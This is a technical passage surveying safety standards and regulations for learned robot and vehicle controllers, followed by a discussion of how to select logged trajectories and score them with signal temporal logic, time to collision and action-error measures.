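ISO 10218 applies to industrial robots (part 1) and to the applications and cells that integrators build around them (part 2). The 2025 edition sets minimum performance levels for particular safety functions, usually level d for a robot strong enough to injure somebody seriously and lower levels for small, slow ones. It also absorbs earlier guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace, and adds cybersecurity requirements. A learned policy may choose the arm's movements as long as safety functions of the required level limit the arm's speed, position or force whatever the policy commands. The warehouse robot would come under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, which also sets performance levels for functions such as detecting people.

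Logged trajectories have a modest role under ISO 10218. If an arm may touch a worker during normal use, the integrator has to check that the contact force and pressure stay within limits. Force and pressure depend on the gripper, the speed and what is behind the worker, so recordings from another installation are not enough to show that the limits are met.

Most of these functions rely on the machine being safe once it stops. A two-legged robot that loses power falls, and could injure the person the stop was meant to protect. An ISO committee is therefore preparing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. The safety of these robots depends partly on the balance controller, which developers now often train by reinforcement learning. Until ISO publishes the standard, developers have to argue for safety from a risk assessment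 and from standards written for machines that can safely be switched off. Their logs may at least be informative about falls, since a walking robot is likely to fall far more often than once in a million hours.

### Guidance for AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses the gap IEC 61508 leaves for learned software. It sorts AI technology into three classes. In class I, engineers can apply the existing safety standards. In class II, they cannot meet those standards in full but can identify the properties the AI needs and find other ways to show it has them. In class III, no known methods are sufficient.

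The report also classifies AI by how it is used. At usage level A, the AI is part of a safety-related system. At level B, engineers use it only as a development tool. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D, it is separated well enough from the safety function to rule out any effect. If a learned controller drives the warehouse robot and an independent scanner triggers the protective stop, the controller is at level C, because unsafe driving would make the robot depend on the stop more often.

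Logs are well suited to measuring that dependence. Version A's recordings would show how often the scanner had to intervene, say twice an hour. If version B needed ten interventions an hour, the developer would know that it relied more on the safeguard, but the developer can measure B's rate only from runs in which B is in control.

TR 5469 contains no requirements, so a developer cannot claim to comply with it. ISO and IEC are drafting TS 22440 to supply them, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Part 3, which contains the examples, was a committee draft in April 2026. National members can still ask for changes to the technical content at that stage.

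### The EU Machinery Regulation

Under Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006, manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves. However, a notified body (an independent assessor designated by a member state) must take part in assessing safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that perform safety functions, and machines with such systems built in, even if the manufacturer follows a standard.

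The rule applies to learned software only where that software provides a safety function. It probably would not cover a learned navigation controller with an independent scanner, but it probably would cover a network that replaced the scanner and recognised people in camera images. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", which could mean only software that keeps changing in use or any software that acquired its behaviour through training. Most release candidates are frozen networks that stop learning before installation, so the narrower reading would exempt most of the controllers that developers release. That is hard to reconcile with the reasons for the rule, since a frozen network is just as opaque as one that is still learning.

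Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and let people correct it at any time. They must record data about safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year so that authorities can check whether the machine conforms. In effect, the law requires trajectories only from machines already in use. Before sale, the manufacturer can include logs in the technical documentation. The Regulation has no rule on how many runs are enough or whether runs of an earlier version count.

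The Digital Omnibus, which amends the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026) and removed machinery from the Act's direct application. Without this change, robot makers would have had a second set of duties under the AI Act. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under certain EU laws, which included the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission can now add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation instead, so robot makers will have one law to follow, although part of it is still unwritten.

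### Standards for road vehicles

Car companies also have reliability targets, under ISO 26262, the automotive version of IEC 61508. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes how users of the standard analyse hazards, set and rate safety goals, and trace the resulting requirements to tests. The standard deals with faults, such as a short circuit or a programming error. But a learned driving controller can cause a crash when nothing has broken, for instance because fog hides a cyclist from its camera.

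ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from the limits of a system's performance or from foreseeable misuse. It classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers reduce the risk in the known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. Logged trajectories are valuable in this search because a recorded near miss can reveal a hazard the developer didn't know about. They are much weaker evidence that few unknown hazards remain, especially when the next controller will enter situations that the last one avoided.

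ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI components in vehicles. It sets requirements for datasets, training and monitoring in service, and developers must produce an argument that the component is safe. Logged data can meet some of the dataset requirements if the developer can explain why it represents the intended operating domain, but the finished controller still needs separate testing.

UL 4600 lists the many topics that a safety case for an autonomous vehicle must address, and it requires independent assessment. It sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate. A developer must choose and track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would reveal that a claim in the safety case is false. For a claim that the car reliably notices pedestrians, an indicator might be the number of times per 1,000 kilometres that the software loses sight of a pedestrian it had already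 detected. The developer can measure this rate directly from the released version's logs, while logs from the previous version give only an indication of what to expect.

### UN Regulation No. 185 and the Global Technical Regulation

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body, adopted two closely related texts on automated driving. It needed two because its members belong to different treaties, as the law firm Bennett Jones explains in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement between countries where an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale, such as the EU members, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes China, as well as the United States and Canada, where manufacturers certify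 their own vehicles.

Both texts concern systems that perform the whole driving task within a stated operating domain, including those that can ask a human to take over. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some small four-wheelers, according to the GlobalAutoRegs database in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules are based on the assumption that the software does not change how it drives by learning in the vehicle. A learned controller is therefore acceptable if its developer trains it beforehand and freezes it, and the machinery law's question about "self-evolving" behaviour hardly arises.

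An automated driving system (ADS) has to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", which is a qualitative standard. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley quotes the January 2026 draft of the global text, under which "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the system must try to make it less severe. Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft.

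In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed official guidance telling manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the human level. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records that the guidance would permit comparison with a reference driver as well as methods based on behaviour. An older rule, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, defines a reference driver who reacts to danger after 0.75 seconds and then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 km/h, that driver covers 12.5 metres before braking. An engineer can take a logged scene in which another car cuts in, calculate whether the reference driver would have avoided a crash, and require the automated system to avoid it too. The method works only for scenes simple enough to have a clear right response. A reference driver defined by three or four numbers also leaves out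 anticipation, such as noticing that a child is about to run after a ball.

Under the safety management system requirement, a manufacturer must show that its organisation can manage safety from development until the vehicles leave service. This includes periodic audits, some by outsiders. According to Bennett Jones, the obligations also extend to suppliers and software developers. The audits examine the company rather than the controller. For logged data, an auditor might ask who decides which runs to keep, who labels the near misses, and whether the people who train a controller can see its verification data. A well-run company can still release a bad controller, but auditors can find some faults that no set of trajectories would reveal, such as a habit of deleting runs that went wrong.

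Under the draft, the manufacturer must submit a safety case showing that the system presents no unreasonable risk in its operating domain, and must describe that domain by places, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic. Sidley regards the safety case as the draft's "center of gravity". When WP.29 discussed the drafts in March 2026, Japan's representative said that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass and fail criteria.

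No clause that Sidley or Bennett Jones describes sets how much weight logs from an earlier version carry as evidence, even if a carmaker has millions of kilometres of them. The assessor has to judge the carmaker's argument that the logs are relevant.

According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the global text, manufacturers must combine simulation, closed-track tests and tests on real roads. Each method covers some of the others' weaknesses. Simulation can produce thousands of dangerous scenes, track tests use the real car but few scenes, and road tests include real traffic but rarely anything dangerous. Recorded trajectories can contribute to all three, since road tests produce trajectories that engineers can rebuild on a track or in simulation.

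An authority can also run confirmatory tests. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed wording, which GlobalAutoRegs lists, on how assessors should choose the test scenarios. They would start from the driving feature, its operating domain and the scenarios in the safety case, and could also consider the manufacturer's safety claims. This would make the tests relevant to the safety case, but it would also let the manufacturer influence its own examination. A hazard that its engineers never thought of could easily be missing from both the safety case and the tests.

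The manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are good enough to support the conclusions it draws from them. GlobalAutoRegs lists a 10 June 2026 amendment to the draft global text that requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. A toolchain includes the models of the sensors, the vehicle and other road users, and the program that runs them.

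Checking a simulator is one of the best uses of logs. An engineer can reproduce a recorded braking manoeuvre in simulation and compare the two stopping distances. If they agree on dry roads between 20 and 80 km/h, the developer has some support for using the simulator under those conditions, but none yet for ice. Agreement on braking also does not show whether the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones. The requirement to validate simulators has a precedent in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that assist a human driver and includes an annex on the credibility of simulation. It has been in force since September 2024.

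After release, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Bennett Jones's list of reportable events includes collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents, unauthorised modifications and driving outside the operating domain. Driving outside the operating domain may go unreported, because a system that fails to recognise fog, for example, may also fail to record that it was driving in fog.

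Each vehicle needs a data storage system for its automated driving. The June amendment requires recording images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. These images will help an investigator reconstruct a crash, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often crashes happen because they leave out all the driving in which nothing triggered the recorder. The authority also needs the total distance or time driven to calculate a crash rate.

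Developers retrain learned controllers often, and *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) observes that software updates change a vehicle's behaviour in ways that periodic certification cannot track. In June 2024, WP.29 recommended that updates from AI must not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). It is difficult to decide which changes are significant. A manufacturer could replay old inputs through the new controller and report that 99.9% of its commands are nearly unchanged, but the remaining 0.1% might be the ones made when a pedestrian steps out.

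### When and where the UN rules apply

After the June vote, Regulation No. 185 must still go through a six-month objection period before it can take effect. The United Nations (2026) notified its treaty members of the text on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the UN will consider the Regulation adopted and it will take effect the same day, probably 30 January 2027. In its report on the vote, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to be in force in about a month, which cannot be right for this Regulation.

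The global text binds manufacturers only where a country adopts it. Each country decides how much of it to adopt, as the American road safety regulator NHTSA explained in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They include safety management, checks on virtual test results and reporting from vehicles in use. The European Commission (2026) amended them in March, and Bennett Jones expects the EU to add Regulation No. 185 to its approval system soon. China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. China's representative had told a UN working party in January that the national rules build on the global draft and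 contain more detailed provisions. Transport Canada has consulted the public on basing a Canadian standard on the global text.

The United States has no federal system for certifying automated driving. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which do not explicitly address driverless systems, and individual states decide who may operate them. Federal law requires those standards to be specific and objective, so a safety case fits poorly, and Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not adopt the UN text. GlobalAutoRegs notes, however, that NHTSA opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 on voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and safety management. The agency also requires crash reports, within five days for the most severe crashes and monthly for lesser ones, under an amended order in the Federal Register.

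### Aviation

Aviation authorities require very low failure rates and close inspection of software. On a large airliner, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. No developer can demonstrate this from logged flights. Under DO-178C, the accepted standard for airborne software since 2011, developers trace code to requirements and, for the most critical software, show that their tests have exercised every decision in it. Test coverage is almost trivial to achieve for a neural network, since nearly all of its arithmetic runs on any input, but developers cannot trace the network to requirements in any useful sense. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency therefore proposed "learning assurance" in its concept paper on machine learning, which it revised in 2024. As in AMLAS, the developer gives evidence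 about requirements, data and training as well as the finished model. The agency began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, so for now applicants have to agree much of the detail with the authority.

### A reliability target or an argument

Machinery standards mostly set reliability targets for safety functions, while the new vehicle rules require a safety argument for the whole driving system. The difference is one of emphasis, since a robot maker also has to carry out a risk assessment and a carmaker still applies ISO 26262 to its brakes, but it affects what a developer must prove about a learned controller. The maker of the warehouse robot can treat the controller as untrustworthy and prove that the stop works, whereas a carmaker has to argue that the controller itself drives safely.

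The machinery approach can be checked, because a scanner and a brake are simple enough to analyse. The limit is the same for every manufacturer, and the developer can retrain the controller without starting again, provided the new version stays within the assumptions behind the safety function. However, the approach needs a simple action that makes the machine safe. Stopping is usually enough for a robot in an aisle, but it is dangerous for a car on a motorway, and a walking robot cannot just switch off. Meeting the target also does little about hazards that the safety function was not designed to detect, such as the ladder.

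For cars, a safety argument about the whole system is hard to avoid. It can cover a late lane change or a misunderstood hand signal, for which no single safety function exists, and it does not tie manufacturers to one technology. The AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, supported the global draft's preference for performance-based over prescriptive requirements. But manufacturers write these arguments about their own products, with the temptations that critics of safety cases describe, and an assessor who doubts an argument has no agreed figure to judge it against. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as the beginning of a framework, but cautioned against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology.

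The lack of a figure matters more because, under the 1958 agreement, once one country's authority approves a vehicle type, the other participating countries accept the approval. If two authorities would judge the same safety case differently, a manufacturer can apply to the more lenient one and sell in both countries. WP.29 is preparing a guidance document to make authorities' interpretations more consistent, but it will not vote on the document before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). By then, authorities may have been receiving applications under Regulation No. 185 for a month or more.

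## Choosing logged trajectories and scoring them against safety rules

A manufacturer who wants to use recorded runs as evidence has to choose the runs and then decide what counts as a safe run. The standards and regulations leave both decisions mostly to the manufacturer. Bad choices are hard to spot afterwards, because a log that lacks the important runs can be as large and tidy as one that has them.

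### Four properties of a log

AMLAS requires data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate these properties mostly with labelled images and medical records, but a developer can apply them to trajectories too.

Relevance is how closely the data matches the intended operating domain. For images this includes the height of the camera, since an aerial view of a road is no use to a car. For trajectories it also includes how the machine moves. A developer may use runs from a similar machine, but must explain in writing why they are still valid. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, an experimental car handles differently from the planned one. The engineers assume this doesn't affect video used to judge the distance to the car ahead, but the same assumption would be wrong for a log used to judge braking.

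Accuracy is whether the record is true. If the clocks of the warehouse robot's scanner and wheel sensors disagree by a quarter of a second, the robot's logged position is off by 20 cm when it travels at 0.8 m/s. Labels can also be wrong. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which the same model made 30% fewer errors once three specialists had settled the correct labels by discussion instead of by majority vote. People who label near misses in a robot log probably disagree at least as often as those specialists.

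Balance concerns the proportions of different cases in the data. One model for predicting kidney failure was trained on data in which 93.6% of the patients were male, so its average accuracy was a poor guide to its accuracy for women. Similarly, if 95% of a warehouse log comes from the day shift, a controller's average performance on that log is a poor guide to its performance on other shifts.

A log is complete if each condition appears in it at least once. For a road-sign detector with 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations. No log covers them all, so Yang and colleagues propose that the developer set a minimum number of independent runs for each combination before seeing any results. A shortage in one safety-critical combination then blocks release, however large the log is. Their example is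 a hospital robot that must cope with a wheelchair user in a crowded corridor at night on a wet floor. A hundred thousand daytime runs in empty corridors would not count towards that combination. Statistical reuse of old logs also depends on whether they contain the *actions* that a new controller would choose.

### Leakage between training and test runs

If a developer sets aside random moments of a log as test data, the test is far too easy. At 0.8 m/s the warehouse robot moves 8 cm between decisions, so nearly every test moment would have an almost identical neighbour in the training data. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) lists this as a form of leakage, along with a subtler form in which the training and test data come from separate recordings of the same parts of a city.

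Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, measured the subtler kind in NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark for driving software, built from logged drives in four cities. They found that 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They then redrew the split so that each district belonged wholly to training, validation or testing, which cut the overlap to 0.2%. They trained each model once on the old split and once on the new one, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The three models with cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, on a 100-point scale, when the place was absent from their training data. A model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost only 1.5 points.

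The loss came almost entirely from places that the old training drives had passed. DiffusionDrive, for example, lost 6.9 points in those places and 0.7 elsewhere. The share of scenes in which it failed completely rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. Models trained on the old split drew roads that no camera could see, so they must have memorized those roads.

Löwens and colleagues, however, had earlier removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in score for one of the same models, on a test that partly used artificially re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues did the same with two other models and tested them on logged scenes, both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. Poh and colleagues leave open whether memory also helps on re-rendered scenes.

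Robot arms have a similar problem. In the CALVIN benchmark, a simulated arm performs chains of five tasks. The blocks start anywhere within a range during training but always in the same positions in the test. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) drew new test positions from the training range, and one leading policy's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks per chain to 3.14. On another benchmark, they trained small networks on demonstrations recorded close to the test conditions. These networks succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, one fewer than a model about 40 times larger with much broader training.

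Yang and colleagues' remedy is to split a log by site, period and robot, never by neighbouring frames. Which of these matters most depends on the claim. If the warehouse robot will stay in one building, it can legitimately rely on its memory of the shelves, and the developer can test on later dates. If the claim covers other warehouses, the developer has to hold back whole warehouses. A few test samples that lie close to training samples at the borders between sites may do little harm. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), an earlier study of road-mapping software, reports that scores on a geographic split hardly changed after the researchers removed every test sample within 60 metres of a training sample. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a search for similar images, which can find duplicates that remain after a split by date.

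The same dependence makes results look more certain than they are. If the warehouse robot makes 300 decisions in one run, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 300. Poh and colleagues calculate their margins of error by resampling whole drives, because scenes from one drive resemble each other. *BATON* (2026), a benchmark of handovers between drivers and automation, cuts its recordings into overlapping windows that start every half second, and offers a score that counts each handover once.

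### Events that never trigger the recorder

*A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) notes that storing everything a fleet senses is prohibitively expensive. Many vehicles therefore save data only when a trigger fires. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) distinguishes triggers based on a threshold (as in a crash recorder), on something a network recognises (such as a cyclist), and on a mismatch between expected and actual behaviour. "Shadow mode" uses a mismatch trigger. New software runs alongside the active controller without controlling the vehicle, and the vehicle saves data from the moments when the two disagree.

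A trigger that decides which runs to save will save only the kinds of events its designer anticipated. If a warehouse robot saves a run only when it brakes hard, the log will include runs in which it detected a person late but not those in which it failed to detect one, because it didn't brake. Several triggers running at once can also miss events or save the same one twice.

*Kinematic Discriminants of Deceleration Behavior Modes in Car-Following* (2026) searched recordings of motorway traffic for braking. Events selected with a loose threshold of 0.3 m/s² had closing speeds 32% lower than those selected with a stricter one, and the cars had 51% longer before they would have collided. The looser threshold picked up a gentler kind of behaviour, so a developer can't treat those events as extra examples of emergency braking.

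The best remedy is to record everything for a limited fleet. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) describes an American study that recorded ordinary drivers from the time they started the car until they turned it off, over 34.5 million miles. An algorithm searched the recordings for harsh acceleration, swerves and safety-system activations, and people labelled the confirmed events in detail. The researchers also kept a set of routine driving for comparison. The search still looked for known signs of trouble, but anyone who thinks of a new sign can search the continuous recordings again.

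A cheaper remedy is to save some runs at random as well, which exposes common blind spots but will usually miss rare accidents. If the warehouse developer kept 100 of the 10,000 runs this way, a fault that occurs in 5% of runs and sets off no trigger would almost certainly appear in the sample. The sample would have only about a 4% chance of including any of the 4 contacts, assuming they happened in separate runs.

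### Runs that end in a takeover

When a person takes control to prevent an accident, the log does not show whether one would have happened. Statisticians call this informative censoring, because the observation stops early for a reason connected with the outcome. Deleting these runs removes the most worrying cases from the log, while counting them as successes credits the controller for the operator's work.

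Yang and colleagues report the uncertainty as a range. If k of n runs ended badly and m ended in a takeover with no known outcome, the share of bad runs lies between k/n and (k + m)/n. With 500 runs, none known to have ended badly and 12 unresolved takeovers, the share lies between 0 and 2.4%. That range covers only those 500 runs. If all 12 would have ended badly and the runs are independent, the 95% upper limit for the underlying rate is 3.9%. An operator's note that a takeover was "just precautionary" does not narrow the range, because it doesn't establish what the machine would have done. Simulating the rest of the run can sometimes establish that.

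Takeovers also make it unclear when responsibility passes from the system to the driver. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of drivers taking over from systems that assist with steering and speed. They reviewed 6,206 in detail, after leaving out planned manoeuvres such as turns. In 65.6% of the cases where the driver braked or steered, the driver began before the system disengaged, so the last moments that the log attributes to the system were partly the driver's work.

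The danger often peaks after the handover. Wang and Zhou selected 2,031 events in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the car came closer to a collision, measured in time, in the next five seconds than in the previous five. Where drivers braked, the average low point in time to collision came about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. A log cut off at disengagement will therefore usually miss the closest approach in events of this kind. The 78.5% figure does not show that drivers made matters worse, because a gap that is already shrinking keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect.

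The recorder should therefore keep running for a few seconds after a takeover. Gao and colleagues also want it to mark the autonomous, human and resumed parts of a run separately, and to store both the action the controller proposed and the one the machine executed. They count the whole run as assisted if a robot misses a mug, a person helps, and the robot then finishes the task alone.

### Machines that have changed since the recording

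An accurate log can go out of date when someone fits a new sensor, the brakes wear or the robot starts to carry heavier loads. Yang and colleagues show how much such changes can matter, using an example in which a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 1.0 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2.0 m/s², so it stops after 0.7 seconds. In that time the person covers 1.12 metres and the robot 0.45 metres. An allowance of 0.33 metres, mainly for position errors, brings the required separation to 1.90 metres.

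If braking weakens to 1.2 m/s², the reaction takes 0.06 seconds longer and the allowance for position error grows by 0.10 metres, the required separation becomes 2.86 metres. A 2.0-metre gap in the old log was sufficient when it was recorded, but it would now be 0.86 metres too short.

To deal with this, the developer can store the payload, calibration, firmware and hardware version with every run, measure braking and reaction time again on the release candidate, and score the old runs against the new figures. This works for distances and speeds. But if the developer has moved the camera, the old images show the world from the old position, and the developer usually has to record new runs.

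### Rules about values over time

Once the developer has chosen the runs, a program can check each one against rules written in a language such as signal temporal logic (STL). STL is a form of temporal logic that works directly on measured quantities such as speed and distance, whereas the office-robot example needed ready-made facts such as "occupied". An STL rule combines comparisons, such as "speed is below 0.3 m/s", using *and*, *or*, *not*, *always*, *eventually* and *until*. It can also set time limits, as in "eventually, within 5 seconds".

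STL also gives each run a robustness score, which is positive if the run keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. The size of the score is the margin. The program calculates it as follows:

- For "distance is at least 0.5", the score is the distance minus 0.5.
- For *and*, it is the lower of the two scores, and for *or* the higher.
- For *not*, the sign changes.
- For *always*, it is the lowest score at any moment, and for *eventually* the highest.

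Take this rule for the warehouse robot: whenever it moves faster than 0.3 m/s, it must stay at least 0.5 metres from people. In other words, at every moment either the speed is at most 0.3 or the distance is at least 0.5. The score at each moment is therefore the larger of (0.3 − speed) and (distance − 0.5), and the score of the run is the lowest of these. For a run with three recorded moments:

| Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | 0.3 − speed | Distance − 0.5 | Score |
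|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.62 | −0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.10 |

The run scores −0.05 and fails, because at 0.5 m/s the robot was 5 cm too close.

The 0.12 in this table is in metres and the 0.10 is in metres per second, so comparing them makes no sense. If the engineer enters distances in centimetres, the middle moment scores −0.2 instead of −0.05, and speed now determines the score. The run still fails, because changing units never changes a sign, but the size of the margin is no longer meaningful. Yang and colleagues criticise the same mistake in release criteria, writing that a raw minimum across different units "means nothing". One can instead divide each difference by its limit. The scores become 0.24, −0.10 and 0.33, and the run falls short by 10% of the required distance. This scaling treats a tenth too fast as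 equal to a tenth too close, which is a safety judgement that somebody should write down.

The score does not reflect how long a violation lasts, so a run that is 5 cm too close for a tenth of a second gets the same −0.05 as one that is 5 cm too close for 20 seconds. It can also miss violations, because the log contains only samples. If a person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.4 m/s, the gap shrinks by 24 cm between one recorded decision and the next, so the robot may have come too close between samples even if the score is slightly positive.

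### SAFE-SMART: scoring, retraining and scoring again

Sanano, An and colleagues (2025) built a development loop around these scores in *SAFE-SMART* and later renamed the method ROVER. People acting as regulators write the rules in STL and score 100 runs of a controller without looking inside it. People acting as designers read the scores, change the reward function, retrain the controller and submit 100 new runs. The researchers tried this with controllers trained by reinforcement learning for the racing game Mario Kart, on one track without opponents, and for a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that had to reach random targets among obstacles.

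In the game, the designers raised the penalty for leaving the track, added one for speeding and relaxed the one for slow laps. For the robot, they raised the penalty for being near obstacles and added a small one for jerky turning. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 that followed each rule, and the score of the worst run.

| Rule | Kept before | Kept after | Worst before | Worst after |
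|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game: stay below 900 metres a minute | 30 | 83 | −12 | −10 |
| Game: return to the track within 60 steps of leaving it | 8 | 99 | −19 | −19 |
| Game: finish a lap within 1,100 steps | 86 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot: ease off within 50 steps of a sharp turn | 9 | 36 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the target within 800 steps | 18 | 54 | −1.65 | −0.88 |
| Robot: move away within 50 steps of coming within 0.5 m of an obstacle | 45 | 67 | −0.23 | −0.23 |

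More runs kept every rule after retraining, and the differences are too large to be chance. The last two columns matter more for safety, and the worst run was as bad as before on three of the six rules. The retrained robot still broke the sharp-turn rule in 64 of 100 runs.

It is less clear that the scores caused the improvement. Sanano and colleagues trained the original TurtleBot3 controller for 500 episodes and describe it as poorly trained. The retrained controller had a few hundred more episodes. A controller with the same extra training and the old reward might have improved too, but they did not train one for comparison.

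The margins also added little in the game. The track rule tests a yes-or-no fact, "on the track", which has no margin to measure. Its scores for the 100 runs sum to −1,740 before retraining and 80 after it. The totals would be exactly the same if every passing run scored 1 and every failing run scored −19, so the score probably showed only whether a run passed or failed.

The researchers also ran both versions of the robot controller on a real TurtleBot3 at half speed in an enclosure 2.5 metres square. They report that the original often failed to reach its target and that the retrained version succeeded, though it turned more than in simulation. They give no counts. Hardware tests can expose more serious problems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot for grasping space debris with 20 formal requirements. Some of these seemed to be met in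 simulation until tests on a physical rig revealed the limits of the hardware.

Sanano and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be unsuitable for rules about events that rarely or never occur in the recorded runs. This is a serious restriction, because runs in which no children appear get a perfect score on a rule about children in the aisle.

### Time to collision

Many engineers use a simpler measure called time to collision, which is the gap between two objects divided by the speed at which it is closing. This gives the time left before they touch if neither changes speed or direction. Wang and Zhou trace the measure to Hayward in 1972. Engineers can calculate it without a rule book, and it is always in seconds.

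Time to collision can also rank moments differently from a distance rule. Suppose the robot in the warehouse example was heading straight for someone standing still at each of the three moments. The times to collision are 0.78, 0.9 and 1.5 seconds. The most urgent moment is the one at 0.8 m/s, even though the robot was obeying the rule, because it was moving faster then and the half-metre limit doesn't change with speed.

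Time to collision also has weaknesses. If the robot follows 20 cm behind a worker at the same speed, the gap is not closing and the time to collision is infinite, yet the robot will hit the worker's heels if he stops. When the closing speed is close to zero, a small sensor error can change the result from five seconds to fifty. The lowest value in a run also doesn't show how long the danger lasted, so researchers have added measures of the time spent below a threshold and of the braking needed to avoid contact. An engineer can use any of these quantities in an STL rule, such as "time to collision always exceeds 2 seconds", alongside the distance rule.

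### Dangerous runs that keep every rule

The warehouse rule allows any distance, including zero, when the robot moves below 0.3 m/s, so a robot that pushes a worker against a shelf at 0.2 m/s scores 0.10 throughout and passes. None of the three TurtleBot3 rules forbids a collision either. A robot that bumps into an obstacle and backs away within 50 steps still satisfies the obstacle rule.

An engineer who notices such a gap can add another rule, but some dangers go unnoticed because of what the log contains. The log records the distance to the nearest person the robot *detected*. If the scanner misses someone crouching by a pallet, the recorded distance stays large and the run gets an excellent score, unless a separate sensor detects that person. In the collision with the ladder, the robot kept its distance from the worker carrying the ladder. A robot that parks in front of a fire exit also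 breaks no rule about speed or distance.

Yang and colleagues likewise warn that a zero on their proposed alarm score for robots in service means only that the monitored signals are within their limits. Adding a rule after each surprise helps with that surprise. To find others before they cause an accident, the developer can have people watch a random sample of the runs with the best scores, which nobody would otherwise have a reason to review.

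## Comparing a controller's outputs with the log

The distance and speed rules score what version A did. To learn something about version B from the same log, the developer can run an open-loop comparison, in which B computes a command for each of the 3 million recorded decisions and a program averages the differences between B's commands and A's.

The average measures how closely B agrees with A, not how safe B is. In the runs where A hit something, B would get a perfect score by issuing the same commands that led to the contact.

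### The measures

Action error is the difference between two commands. If aᵢ is the logged command at moment i and âᵢ is the candidate's, the two usual averages over N moments are:

mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |aᵢ − âᵢ|

mean squared error = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)²

Mean squared error gives large errors more weight than mean absolute error does. Suppose one controller's steering is off by 1° at each of 100 decisions, while another's is exactly right 99 times and off by 10° once. Both have a mean squared error of 1 square degree, but their mean absolute errors are 1° and 0.1°, respectively. Both averages count the 10° error the same whether it happened in an empty aisle or beside a worker.

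Many controllers output a planned path instead of a single command. Average displacement error is the mean distance between the planned positions and the logged positions at the same times, and final displacement error is the distance at the last of those times. If a controller plans two seconds ahead in four steps, and its positions are 2, 5, 11 and 22 cm from the logged ones, the average error is 10 cm and the final error is 22 cm. Neither measure depends on the direction of the error, so an error towards a person's foot scores the same as an equally large one towards open floor.

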